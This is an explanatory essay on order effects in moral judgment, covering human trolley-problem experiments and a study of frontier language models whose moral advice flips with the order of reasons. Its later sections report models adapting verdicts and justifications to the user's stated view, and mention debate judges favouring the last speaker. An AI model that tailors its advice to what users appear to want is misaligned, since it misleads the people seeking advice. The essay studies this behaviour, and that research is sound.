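# Order effects in AI moral deliberation and what they mean for value extrapolation

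## When the order of moral considerations should not matter

People now ask large language models what they ought to do, and the advice can depend on the order in which they give their reasons. Suppose a shopper with a small budget needs a large number of supplies for a charity event. She finds cheap goods in a dollar store and notices that they come from sweatshops. She tells a model first that buying them would let her afford everything the event needs, and then that her money would support unethical labor. The model advises her not to buy them. A second shopper in the same position gives the same reasons in the opposite order, and the model advises her to buy the goods.

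Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, put this dilemma and 199 others to four frontier models. The two answers above are illustrative, but the models in that experiment did switch between recommending an act and advising against it in 13 to 22 percent of cases when the order of the reasons changed. The stakes are small for a shopper but larger for proposals in which models deliberate about values on people's behalf, because these proposals treat the outcome as a guide to what is right or to what people want.

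### Terms

An order effect is a change in judgment that comes only from the sequence of the considerations, cases or options. In a recency effect, the later consideration gets more weight because of its position, as it did for both shoppers, while in a primacy effect the earlier one does. A verdict flip is a switch between two versions of one case, either from recommending an act to advising against it or from one choice to the other.

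Position bias and framing effects are easy to confuse with order effects. Position bias is a tendency to favor an option because of its place in a list, regardless of its content. A model that leans toward "A" will still lean toward "A" after someone swaps the contents of A and B. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by wording or point of view while the facts of the case stay the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests for framing effects by retelling a dilemma in the first or third person. The paper also has models explain themselves before giving a verdict. This changes the order of the explanation and the verdict, but not the order of the considerations, so a resulting change in verdict is not an order effect in the sense used here.

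The property that order effects violate is order invariance. Write J(a, b) for the judgment a person or model reaches after considering a and then b. The judgment is order-invariant if

J(a, b) = J(b, a),

and likewise for a longer list if J gives the same result for every permutation of it. Four considerations have 24 orderings and ten have more than three million, so nobody tests long lists completely. Researchers usually work with pairs and use counterbalancing, which means running a question in every order, or in both, and comparing or averaging the answers.

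Whether a model shows an order effect can depend on whether J stands for a verdict or a degree of confidence. A model might be 70 percent confident in an act when the considerations come in one order and 55 percent confident when they come in the other. It recommends the same act both times, so the order changes its confidence but not its verdict.

### Why invariance is the default

The simplest argument for invariance comes from probability theory. Suppose the shopper begins undecided, with odds of 1:1 that buying is the right choice. The strength of an argument is the factor by which it multiplies those odds: it measures how much more likely the argument would be to hold up if buying were right than if buying were wrong. Let the reason for buying have strength 3 and the reason against have strength 1/2. Bayes' rule multiplies:

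1 × 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and 1 × 1/2 × 3 = 1.5.

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60 percent. One route passes through 75 percent and the other through 33 percent, but both end at 60 percent. The shopper also doesn't need to remember how she got to the halfway point. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, calls this second property prior sufficiency, meaning that the latest probability already contains everything that matters from the past.

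The example assumes that each argument has a fixed strength, unaffected by the other. Bayes' rule gives the same result in either order even without that assumption. If two friends pass on the same rumor, the second report adds nothing to the first, whichever friend speaks first.

However, even rules that look sensible can easily make the result depend on order. Jeffrey conditioning, a generalization of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence, lets an experience set the probability of a claim to a new value. If one experience sets it to 75 percent and the next sets it to 33, the thinker ends at 33, but in the reverse order she ends at 75. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) describes philosopher Hartry Field's 1978 solution, which treats the experience as a multiplier on the previous probability. Because multiplication commutes, the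 order no longer matters. Similarly, someone who treats each new reason in an argument as an instruction to move to a particular verdict will always end up agreeing with whoever spoke last.

Compromising with peers has the same weakness. *The commutativity of evidence*, a paper on disagreement between equally competent people, argues that a thinker who adjusts toward each peer in turn gets a result that depends on whom she met first. Suppose she is 80 percent confident that an act is right and moves halfway toward each peer's view. If she meets a peer at 20 percent and then one at 60, she goes to 50 and then to 55. If she meets them in the other order, she goes to 70 and then to 45. The order alone determines whether she ends up thinking the act is more likely right than wrong. If she had heard both peers first and then averaged the three opinions, she would have ended at about 53 percent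 in either order.

Language models seem prone to a related fault. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured how much weight a model gives its own earlier view after an outside message proposes an answer. On arithmetic problems, the weight ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across the nine models they measured, while Bayes' rule requires a weight of one. Their formula uses the weight as an exponent on the earlier odds, so a low weight reduces the effect of the first argument, while the second counts in full. With a weight of one half, odds of 3 fall to about 1.73, and an argument of strength 1/2 then lowers them to 0.87, which is below even. The table applies this to the shopper's case.

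| | For (3), then against (1/2) | Against (1/2), then for (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, after one argument | 75% | 33% |
| Bayes' rule, after both | 60% | 60% |
| Earlier view at half weight, after both | 46% | 68% |

The last row shows a verdict flip. The measured weights need not hold for moral argument, since arithmetic has right answers and moral dilemmas may not. But the mechanism can by itself produce exactly the pattern in the dollar store. The mechanism is also not a fixed feature of language models. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) reports that models trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant on a recommendation task were unaffected when the researchers shuffled the evidence.

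Order invariance requires only that a moral judgment depend on which considerations are presented, not on their order. The considerations need not add up or have fixed weights. One may cancel another or reverse its force, as long as the same collection produces the same judgment. A skeptic may object that moral reasons are not evidence, since the sweatshops are part of what makes buying wrong rather than a clue to some hidden fact about whether it is right. That is a fair objection to the numbers, but the standard of order invariance still applies. Tennant and colleagues compare a model that fails this standard with one that calculates 3 + 1 as 4 and 1 + 3 as 5. The differing answers show that something has gone wrong, even without seeing the model's working.

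In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Thomas Kelly imagines a thinker who, once she holds a view, dismisses all later evidence against it as misleading. If two equally reliable authorities disagree about a claim, whichever she consults first settles her opinion for good, even if she picked that one because the office was closer to her home. If she knows her own habits, she also knows that she would now believe the opposite if she had consulted the other one first. Kelly uses such cases to support what he calls the Commutativity of Evidence Principle: so far as reasonable belief depends on a person's total evidence, the order in which it arrived makes no difference. The opposite fault is to always agree with the latest argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) counts a judge who does this as a bad judge, alongside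 one whom no argument can move.

Passing the test is only weak evidence of good moral judgment, though, since a model that answered "buy" to every question would also pass. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a less extreme case, in which training more than halved how often a model reversed its verdict when two options were swapped, but its moral judgment did not improve.

### When order may rightly matter

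A judgment can be sensitive to order and still be reliable. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, show that the principle that order-sensitive judgments are unreliable is ambiguous. It is false on one reading, and on the other it would also discredit deliberation, testimony, memory and perception, which are all sensitive to order in the relevant sense. A usable standard has to allow for cases where order legitimately matters, and there are at least three.

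The order in which a person raises considerations may carry information. Someone who opens with the sweatshops and mentions the budget as an afterthought may be showing what worries her most, which is useful to know when advising her. In a conversation, a reason raised late can also show what she wants to hear. Tennant and colleagues note that users may bring up new considerations in later turns to persuade a model to change its answer. A model that yields because she seems to want a different answer is showing sycophancy, the tendency to shift its answer toward what the user appears to believe or want. A recency effect in conversation may therefore be partly sycophancy, and a test that varies only the order cannot separate the two.

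A later argument may also be a reply to an earlier one. For example, "The workers' own union has asked customers not to boycott" is a reply to the point about sweatshops, and it may puzzle the reader or seem irrelevant if it comes first. In such cases, changing the order changes what the words convey, so an experimenter who wants to test the effect of order alone has to write each consideration so that it makes sense by itself.

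The order can also matter because of commitments the shopper makes. If she hears only the reason for buying and promises the organizers that the supplies are on their way, she has already made a promise when she learns about the sweatshops. If she had learned about them first, she might never have made it. It may be right to advise her differently in the two cases, because the facts differ.

In all three cases someone could write the difference down as a further consideration: "she raised this first," "this replies to that," "she has promised." Once that consideration is on the list, the judgment can again be independent of the list's order. This suggests a rough test, which is to count a suspected order effect as an error if nobody can state what the sequence added, or if the addition has no bearing on what ought to be done.

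Kelly's own hard case is more troublesome. People tend to examine evidence against their beliefs more closely than evidence for them. Suppose a state with capital punishment has fewer murders than its neighbor. Someone who believes the death penalty deters murder will probably accept the obvious explanation, while a disbeliever will look for another and may find a good one. Two people who met the same statistics in opposite orders can thus come to know of different explanations, and how far a fact supports a theory depends on which rival explanations a person knows of. In Kelly's view they no longer share the same total evidence, so each may be reasonable and the principle survives. But the process is path dependent, because its end state depends on the route taken as well as on the starting views and the total information. Kelly does not think this alone makes the resulting beliefs unreasonable,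 though he thinks anyone who knows about the mechanism should hold the beliefs it favored with less confidence.

The order of considerations can also change what a model reads when it replies after each one. Its first reply adds arguments and suggestions that it reads again before writing the second, so the two orders give it different material. This could explain why its verdict flips, but it does little to justify the flip, since the added material differs only because of the order and the person asking for advice gave the same reasons both times.

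Order invariance is compatible with defeasible moral reasoning, in which new facts can overturn a conclusion that was sound without them. Tennant and colleagues give the example of a promise to meet a friend for coffee. The promise is a good reason to go until the person learns on the way that their child has had a medical emergency. The new fact should change the verdict. Order invariance requires only that the same complete set of facts lead to the same verdict, whatever order they arrive in. Someone who hears of the emergency first and remembers the coffee afterwards should also stay with the child. A model should likewise change its mind mid-conversation when it learns something important, but its final verdict should not depend on which fact came first.

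### Telling an order effect from noise

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose a model recommends buying 90 percent of the time in either order. If an experimenter runs each order once, the two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent, even though order has no effect. If the model recommends buying 50 percent of the time, the probability is one half. The flip rate, which is how often answers change between orders, therefore means little without the rerun rate, which is how often they change between identical runs. A flip rate is evidence of an order effect if it clearly exceeds the rerun rate, or if the changes lean in a consistent direction, which random variation alone would not be expected to produce.

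Suttle and Lillis made a comparison of this kind using fifteen legal appeals on which the real judges had split. They gave twenty model configurations the arguments of both sides, then repeated the trials with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. Between 11 and 58 percent of the rulings changed, depending on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger reasoning budget, 18 percent changed. Without any arguments, that model gave its most common answer to a case 97 percent of the time, which implies that two runs would disagree at most about 6 percent of the time. The gap is large, but the baseline is imperfect because good arguments on both sides can turn an easy case into a close one, and rulings in close cases vary more between runs. Rerunning the same arguments in the same order would have been a stricter comparison.

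The legal experiment also shows why a model can have one sign of an order effect without the other. Eight of the twenty configurations leaned significantly toward one position, three toward the party presented first and five toward the second. Sonnet had no significant lean, even though its rulings changed three times as often as expected from the baseline. A model can favor the first party in some cases and the second in others, and averaging then hides the instability.

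Conversely, a real lean can be too small to see in a handful of runs. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) put each question to each model 33 times, 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times in the other. All 33 answers agreed in 83 percent of question-model pairs, but the repeated runs still showed a lean of 2.1 percentage points toward the option listed first.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence instead of its verdict. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) takes a model's stated belief when a piece of evidence comes first and subtracts the average when the same piece comes later. A positive difference indicates primacy. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) directly read the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. This removes the randomness of sampling, but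 it captures the model's choice before it has reasoned. Tennant and colleagues chose settings that suppress most of the randomness but, because of cost, used a single random seed per model. They don't report how often verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun, so the consistent lean toward the later consideration is stronger evidence than their flip rates.

Flip rates also depend on how evenly balanced the cases are, and rerunning the experiment does not correct for this. The same small order effect will reverse many verdicts in a set of close dilemmas and almost none in a set of easy ones, so a flip rate of 20 percent in one experiment and 10 percent in another does not show that the first model is twice as sensitive to order.

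### Three proposals that rely on deliberation

A person reaches reflective equilibrium by adjusting their moral principles and their judgments about cases until they fit together. A language model could help by pointing out conflicts and suggesting revisions. The fit is supposed to give the final views their authority. But fit alone cannot do that if the same person would have reached different views that fit together equally well by starting from a different case.

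Debate is a method for overseeing AI systems that are stronger than their judge. The systems argue opposing sides and the judge decides, in the hope that the better case tends to win. If the judge favors whoever speaks last, a debater with the weaker case can win because of the speaking order.

Value extrapolation means working out what a person or group would value after more information, thought and growth. Its best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on. Yudkowsky used the word "spread" for how far such a wish is unpredictable or has several probable outcomes. A claim about what someone would want after hearing all the arguments assumes that they would want the same thing if they heard the arguments in a different order.

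## Trolley problems in reversed order: the evidence from professional philosophers

Value extrapolation starts from people's own moral judgments, which also change with the order in which cases are presented. Much of the evidence comes from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about killing one person to save five. In the Switch version, a runaway boxcar is heading toward five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Most people think pushing the man is wrong, while many accept flipping the switch. But people who read Push first judge flipping the switch more harshly.

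Some philosophers doubted that order effects would extend to experts. Ordinary people's poor intuitions about infinity are no reason to distrust mathematicians, and training in ethics might likewise protect against irrelevant influences. Professional philosophers also know the arguments and have had years to think about them, which is part of what value extrapolation would involve. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested them twice, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) and *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015).

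### Philosophers compared with everyone else

The 2012 experiment compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and with non-academics. Participants read short cases one at a time, in varying order, and rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. Some pairs of cases resembled Switch and Push. Others concerned moral luck, where the same reckless act has different outcomes, such as a drunk driver hitting a tree in one case and a girl in the other. A third kind contrasted actions with omissions, such as snatching away a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer him one.

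The table gives the share of each group that rated Switch and Push the same.

| | Switch first | Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The 91 ethicists among the philosophers shifted most, though the differences between groups were well within what chance could produce. The order of the cases mostly affects judgments about Switch. People who have just condemned pushing the man tend to condemn flipping the switch as well, but approving of the switch first does not lead people to approve of pushing. The moral luck and action-omission pairs also showed order effects, again of about the same size for philosophers and non-philosophers.

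### From cases to principles

At the end of the experiment, participants answered a question about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect of pursuing it. The doctrine is the standard explanation of why flipping the switch might be acceptable when pushing the man is not. Pushing him uses his death to save the five, while the death on the side track is a side effect of saving them. Participants said whether using a death as a means is morally better, worse or the same, and the researchers counted "worse" as endorsing the doctrine.

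All the philosophers had read the same cases, in different orders, before they were asked about the doctrine of double effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62 percent of those who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46 percent of those who had read Push first. The gap was wider when the order of the moral luck cases was also taken into account. When both pairs of cases were in the order that encourages unequal ratings, 70 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 percent when both were in the opposite order. Among ethicists, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

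Non-philosophers' answers to this question did not depend on order, perhaps because many of them saw no connection between it and the cases. Schwitzgebel suspects that philosophers used their skill to find principles that justified judgments order had already influenced. If so, asking people for their principles instead of their verdicts would not remove the order effect. But the results for other principles were uneven. Order affected philosophers' views of a principle about moral luck but not of one about actions and omissions, and the reverse was true for non-philosophers.

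### Reflection, expertise and a failed replication

The 2015 experiment had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Each rated Switch and either Push or a new case called Drop, in which pulling a lever drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Unlike Push, Drop involves no physical contact, but the person's death is still a means of saving the others. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

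| | Mean rating when read first | Mean rating when read second | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Each case's average rating moved toward its partner's when the case came second, and the average for Switch went from slightly good to slightly bad. Cohen's d measures the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.62 means that someone who read Switch second would rate it worse than someone who read it first about two times in three. The share who rated Push and Switch the same rose from 24 percent with Switch first to 45 percent with Push first. For Drop and Switch, it rose from 46 to 70 percent.

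Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to reflect by considering arguments for and against the position that first attracted them, and by imagining variants of each case and other ways of describing it. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds after each case before the question appeared. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 in the control group. Reflection made participants less likely to rate the two cases the same (39 percent did, compared with 54 percent of the control group). But the order effect did not detectably shrink, although the sample was large enough to give at least a 95 percent chance of detecting even a small difference in its size. This is evidence against brief reflection as a way to reduce order effects. Longer reflection might still reduce them, since a minute and a half is very little thought by the standards of value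 extrapolation.

Order effects were also no smaller among the 77 percent of philosophers who knew the trolley problem and the doctrine, the 40 percent who said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, or the 20 percent who claimed expertise. Among philosophy professors specializing in ethics, the share rating both cases the same rose from 26 percent with Switch first to 56 percent with Switch second, compared with a rise from 42 to 52 percent among the other philosophers. This is no sign that ethicists are less susceptible to order effects, and only weak evidence that they are more susceptible, because the difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance and was one of many comparisons.

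The carry-over to the doctrine of double effect did not replicate. This time 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62 percent after reading Push or Drop first. The new questionnaire had no moral luck or action-omission cases, which may have mattered. Only 66 philosophers who did not know the earlier research were in the condition closest to the original. Among them, 22 of 40 endorsed the doctrine in one order and 14 of 26 in the other, a sample too small to rule out the original 16-point gap. The cases philosophers read did influence their principles. Of those who read Drop, 32 percent said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22 percent of those who read Push. The choice of examples can therefore influence a general view, apart from any effect of their order.

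A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post asked whether telling philosophers about the order effect would help. Schwitzgebel thought that it might, but that it could also strengthen their desire to be consistent, which he and Cushman think is part of the cause.

### Why didn't the philosophers just remember their answers?

Two critiques appeared in *Synthese* in 2015, one of them online ahead of its 2017 print issue. The first, Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, starts from a puzzle about the 2012 results: why did the order of the cases affect some moral philosophers' answers? Moral philosophers have taught these cases and sometimes published on them, so they would naturally repeat their old answers when a survey brings the cases up again. The order in the survey cannot affect an answer from years ago, even if order influenced that answer when the philosopher first formed it.

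Rini considers four explanations for the order effects. The participants may not have been real experts, may have read carelessly, or may never have formed a view and answered only because the survey required it. None of these three would discredit expert judgment. The fourth is that the participants' views are unstable over time, which would do limited damage to expert judgment if they knew their views were unstable. The philosopher John Rawls proposed building moral theory only on "considered judgments," which are confident and stable. A philosopher who finds the trolley problem baffling can therefore leave her reaction to it out of her theory. Rini cites a 2010 experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright in which order had less influence on the judgments that non-philosophers held with high confidence.

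In *Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"*, Buckwalter objects that Rini offers no evidence that philosophers answered from memory. Many of the seventeen scenarios were new to them. In one, a lazy construction worker throws bags of concrete off a roof and kills a passerby. In another, a firefighter can rescue five children only by smashing a window with a beam that will knock a toddler off a platform outside. A philosopher may recognize the type of problem, but she has no earlier answer to these particular cases to remember.

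Schwitzgebel and Cushman saw an early version of Rini's critique and designed the 2015 experiment partly to address it, so they asked participants about familiarity and stability. The result did not fully persuade Rini, because professionals may be reluctant to call their opinions unstable when a survey doesn't suggest that instability can be harmless. Rini had already proposed a better test, which would survey the same philosophers at two different times, record their confidence, and let them answer "no settled view." So far, Wright's results with non-philosophers give some support to the plan of keeping only stable judgments, but the results from philosophers who said their own opinions were stable do not.

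### Could the shift be reasonable?

The second critique, by Horne and Livengood, is harder to answer. They distinguish "genuine" ordering effects, which appear in judgments people make after seeing everything, from "updating" effects, which appear in judgments along the way and may mean only that people learned something. In other experiments they discuss, a single dilemma changed participants' agreement with a general moral belief, even though the researchers had hidden that belief among many others. If a case can teach people something about morality, it should influence how they judge the next one.

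Participants who read Switch first rated it before they had seen Push, while those who read it second had seen both. The two groups had different information when they rated Switch, so their ratings can differ without violating order invariance. For someone new to trolley problems, such a difference could be ordinary learning. A stricter experiment would have asked the first group to rate Switch again after reading Push.

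Learning is a much less plausible explanation of the order effect for a philosopher who has known both cases for years. Reading Push again gives her no new information. If she can predict that thinking about Push will make her judge Switch more harshly, she already has a reason to judge it more harshly now. Yet the effect was no smaller among philosophers who knew the cases. Push might still remind her of something she knew but was not thinking about, or make the victim more vivid. But participants in the reflection condition were told to think about variants before answering, and Push is the obvious variant for most philosophers reading Switch. Their ratings depended on order just as much, though nobody checked which variants they thought of.

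The question about double effect avoids the problem of timing because it came after all the cases. Schwitzgebel points out in reply that the 2012 shift in answers to it is a genuine ordering effect by his critics' own definition, but that shift failed to replicate. The order effect on ratings is therefore well established, though open to a charitable reading. Order may also affect which principles philosophers endorse, which would be much harder to excuse, but this is less certain.

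A desire for consistency can also produce small-scale path dependence, in which each step looks sensible but the result depends on the order. The 2015 participants faced two disasters, a disease and a nuclear meltdown, and chose each time between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. One disaster was described by the number of people saved and the other by the number of deaths, a difference that strongly affects which option people prefer. Whichever wording came first, the second choice moved toward the answer that the first wording encourages. Treating similar cases alike is reasonable, but here the order determined which answer people carried over. The same may be true of someone who condemns pushing and then, for consistency, condemns flipping the switch.

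Horne and Livengood doubt that one pair of dilemmas has a lasting impact on a professional's beliefs. Schwitzgebel agrees, but he worries that opinions may reverse from one occasion to the next. Order could have a more lasting influence if a whole field encounters its examples in the same sequence. In another comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka quoted his own 2008 conjecture about "loop" cases, in which the side track curves back toward the five, so that only the one person's body stops the trolley. Philosophers tend to accept diverting the trolley there, and Otsuka suspects this is because Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the case alongside Switch. He once presented a case like Push and then a loop case to a lecture course, and in a show of hands, most students who ventured an opinion rejected diverting the trolley in the loop case. That is weak evidence, and Schwitzgebel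 and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order of cases and the author's conclusion in a preliminary look at published papers.

### Comparing people with models

Across the two experiments, changing the order of a pair of trolley cases shifted the share of people who treated them alike by roughly 15 to 25 percentage points. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reported that later work had confirmed the findings about philosophers, though researchers had tested only a handful of biases in this group. Wasson and colleagues call it unsettled whether order and wording affect language models more than they affect people.

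The human figures measure something different from the 13 to 22 percent of verdicts that flipped in the dollar-store experiment, although the numbers look close. Schwitzgebel and Cushman changed the order of whole cases, while Tennant and colleagues changed the order of reasons within one case. The human experiments also compared different people, each of whom saw one order. If 30 percent of philosophers would switch from unequal to equal ratings when they read Push first, and 11 percent would switch the other way, the experiment would show a difference of 19 points, although order mattered to 41 percent. A model can answer the same question in both orders without remembering the first attempt, so its flip rate counts changes in both directions. The human figure is only a minimum, so Rini's estimate that order affected only 42 percent of philosophers' answers about double effect (70 minus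 28) holds only if nobody moved the other way.

A fair comparison would have models and people rate the same cases in the same orders on the seven-point scale. They would see one case at a time, with the first case and its rating still visible or remembered when they rate the second. New scenarios such as the firefighter's would be better than Switch and Push, which probably appear many times in models' training text. The comparison should report shifts in scale points rather than Cohen's d, because the standard deviation for people reflects disagreement between individuals, while for a single model it reflects only variation between runs. A model that shifts by 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a d of 1.5, more than twice the human figure for Switch, even though its rating moved less than a third as far. The comparison would also need a rerun rate for people, which Rini's proposal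 to question the same philosophers twice could supply if the order stayed the same both times.

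## Arguments for and against, given in two orders: 48,000 simulated conversations

Tennant and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ran the most direct test so far of order effects in moral advice. They took 200 dilemmas from MoReBench, a collection of moral questions on which reasonable people could disagree. Half are everyday problems like the one in the dollar store, and half are higher-risk choices that an AI agent might face. The researchers used a model to split each dilemma into a description, a proposed action, one reason for the action and one reason against it.

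A script with fixed messages then played the user, while the model under test answered freely. The script gave the two reasons in either order, in one message or two. The user stated no view, leaned toward the action or leaned against it. In some conversations, the user also added a relevant new fact or an irrelevant remark, written either normally or in capital letters to test whether emotion mattered. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 conversations per dilemma, or 12,000 for each of the four models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Every conversation ended with the question "So what do I do?"

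### One dilemma in both orders

The dollar-store conversation always opens with the small budget, the cheap goods, the sweatshops and the question of whether to buy. In the one-message version, both reasons follow immediately. GPT-5.4 Pro received this version with the reason for buying first. It called the choice a tradeoff between two real harms, suggested asking for donations and borrowing supplies, and recommended buying only what the event truly needed. When the shopper asked what to do, it repeated this advice.

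When the reasons come in separate messages, the model replies to the first before it reads the second. In one order, the shopper first says that the cheap goods would let her get everything the event needs. After the model replies, she adds that buying them means supporting unethical labor. The model replies again, and she asks what to do. In the other order, she raises unethical labor first and then the event's needs. Her sentences are the same in both orders, but the model's first reply addresses a different reason.

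Tennant and colleagues don't print any dilemma in both orders, but one of their conversations with Claude shows how advice develops over separate messages. A guest at a resort has discovered "certain facts" about the management, asks whether to expose its unethical practices, and adds that they could keep enjoying their vacation instead. Claude calls this a genuine dilemma, dismisses the vacation as a weak reason, and advises the guest to document and report what they found. The guest then reveals that the management exploits local people and destroys the environment, and Claude says plainly that the guest should act. In the reverse order, Claude would have known about the exploitation from the start and read about the vacation last.

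These two dilemmas test slightly different things. The resort guest's later message adds new facts, while the shopper's opening message already mentions both the budget and the sweatshops, so each reason given later mostly emphasizes a fact already stated. If the order of the reasons changes the verdict in the dollar store dilemma, the order in which the model received the facts can hardly be the cause, because only the order of emphasis changed.

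### What the order changed

To compare free-form advice, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge to score each reply on a nine-point scale from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Zero means "it depends," 0.25 means doing part of the action, and 0.5 means doing most of it. GPT's advice to buy only the essentials would score around 0.25 or 0.5. Two people checked the judge on 50 questions per model. Its scores exactly matched theirs 86 percent of the time, while the two people matched each other 94 percent of the time.

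Changing the order of the reasons flipped the four models' verdicts in 13 to 22 percent of cases, with Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 22 percent. Splitting the same reasons across two messages instead of giving them in one flipped the verdict in 10 to 24 percent of cases. On average, the models gave more weight to the later reason, but this recency effect was statistically significant only when the reasons came in separate messages.

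The researchers estimated the size of these shifts with a regression for ordered scores. The table shows their estimates, converted to the factor by which each change multiplies the odds of advice more favorable to the action. A factor of 1 means no effect.

| | Reason for comes last, one message | Reason for comes last, separate messages | User favors the action instead of opposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
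| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.02 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.04 | 1.64 | 1.61 |

Suppose the arguments come in separate messages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 50 percent chance of recommending the purchase when the argument about sweatshops comes last. When the argument about the event's needs comes last instead, the odds are multiplied by 1.66, which raises the chance to 62 percent.

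"Recency" describes some of these models better than others. Presenting the reasons in separate messages instead of one made all four models more negative when the reason against acting came last, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro became significantly more positive when the reason for acting came last. Claude's shift comes almost entirely from giving more weight to reasons against acting when they come last. That could be caution as much as a general preference for the latest point.

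The order effect was probably stronger in the middle of the conversations than at the end. In the dilemmas about AI agents, the researchers also compared the models' advice just before the user added a relevant new fact. With separate messages, putting the reason in favor last multiplied the odds by about 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.9 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Claude's factor was 1.5 and not significant. These figures are only roughly comparable with the table because they come from a different regression. Still, it makes sense that a strong new fact would reduce some of the earlier difference.

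The new facts changed the models' advice, as they should. In one conversation, the shopper learns that the charity's main donor publicly boycotts the store. Such facts shifted the average advice in everyday dilemmas by as much as 0.66 points on the two-point scale, though Claude's average shifted by at most 0.4. In the dilemmas about AI agents, Claude's average shifted by only 0.15 points when the new fact favored acting. An extra turn with a remark about the weather shifted no model's average by more than 0.03 points, and capital letters made no difference.

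*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports a related effect of conversation format in a healthcare experiment. Nineteen model configurations answered the same questions either within one conversation or in separate prompts. The models chose to allocate treatment between two patients at random in 83 percent of cases within a conversation and in 64 percent with separate prompts. Random allocation was still the most common choice in both formats.

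### Moral deliberative sycophancy

In the conversations where the user stated a view, the script replaced the model's first reply with a question about what the user thought they should do. The user answered that they should, or should not, take the action. This answer moved the final advice of both Gemini models and GPT toward the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, which is 2 to 6.5 percent of the scale. In individual cases, the advice moved by up to 1.5 points. Claude's advice showed no significant shift.

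Tennant and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond a model's verdict to its justifications, and they use the term "moral deliberative sycophancy" for adapting both to the user's view. Many dilemmas have several defensible answers, so a model can argue plausibly for one when it would have defended the opposite just as readily for a different user. Detecting this requires comparing the reply with the one the model would have given to someone who leaned the other way.

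A conversation with Gemini 3.1 Pro illustrates what they mean. The shopper says she thinks she should buy the goods, and Gemini begins by explaining why her choice makes sense. In its final answer, it tells her to buy them and gives her own opinion as one of the reasons, noting that she "already feel[s] that buying them is the most practical choice."

To count such cases, the researchers had a model flag language that rationalizes the user's view. It flagged more replies when the user had stated a view, especially right after they stated it. It also flagged more replies from the models whose verdicts shifted most. But it flagged some replies to users who had stated no view, so the measure picks up more than sycophancy, since any reply that agrees with a plan tends to contain arguments for it. The shift in verdicts is stronger evidence than the flagged language because it comes from comparing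 the same dilemma with and without the stated view.

### How much of this could be noise?

Tennant and colleagues limited noise by setting the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero, but this does not make hosted models fully repeatable. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, edited earlier replies in conversations about practical tasks such as coding and math, also at temperature zero. They selected 60 edits with large effects and ran each three times. Only 43 had the same kind of effect (positive, negative or none) in all three runs. Moral advice may be more or less stable than this.

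The judge also adds noise. If about one in seven of its scores differs from a human's, and the errors are independent, about a quarter of all pairs contain at least one such score. Many of these differences may be too small to reverse a verdict, but the paper reports only how often the scores matched exactly, not how far apart they were.

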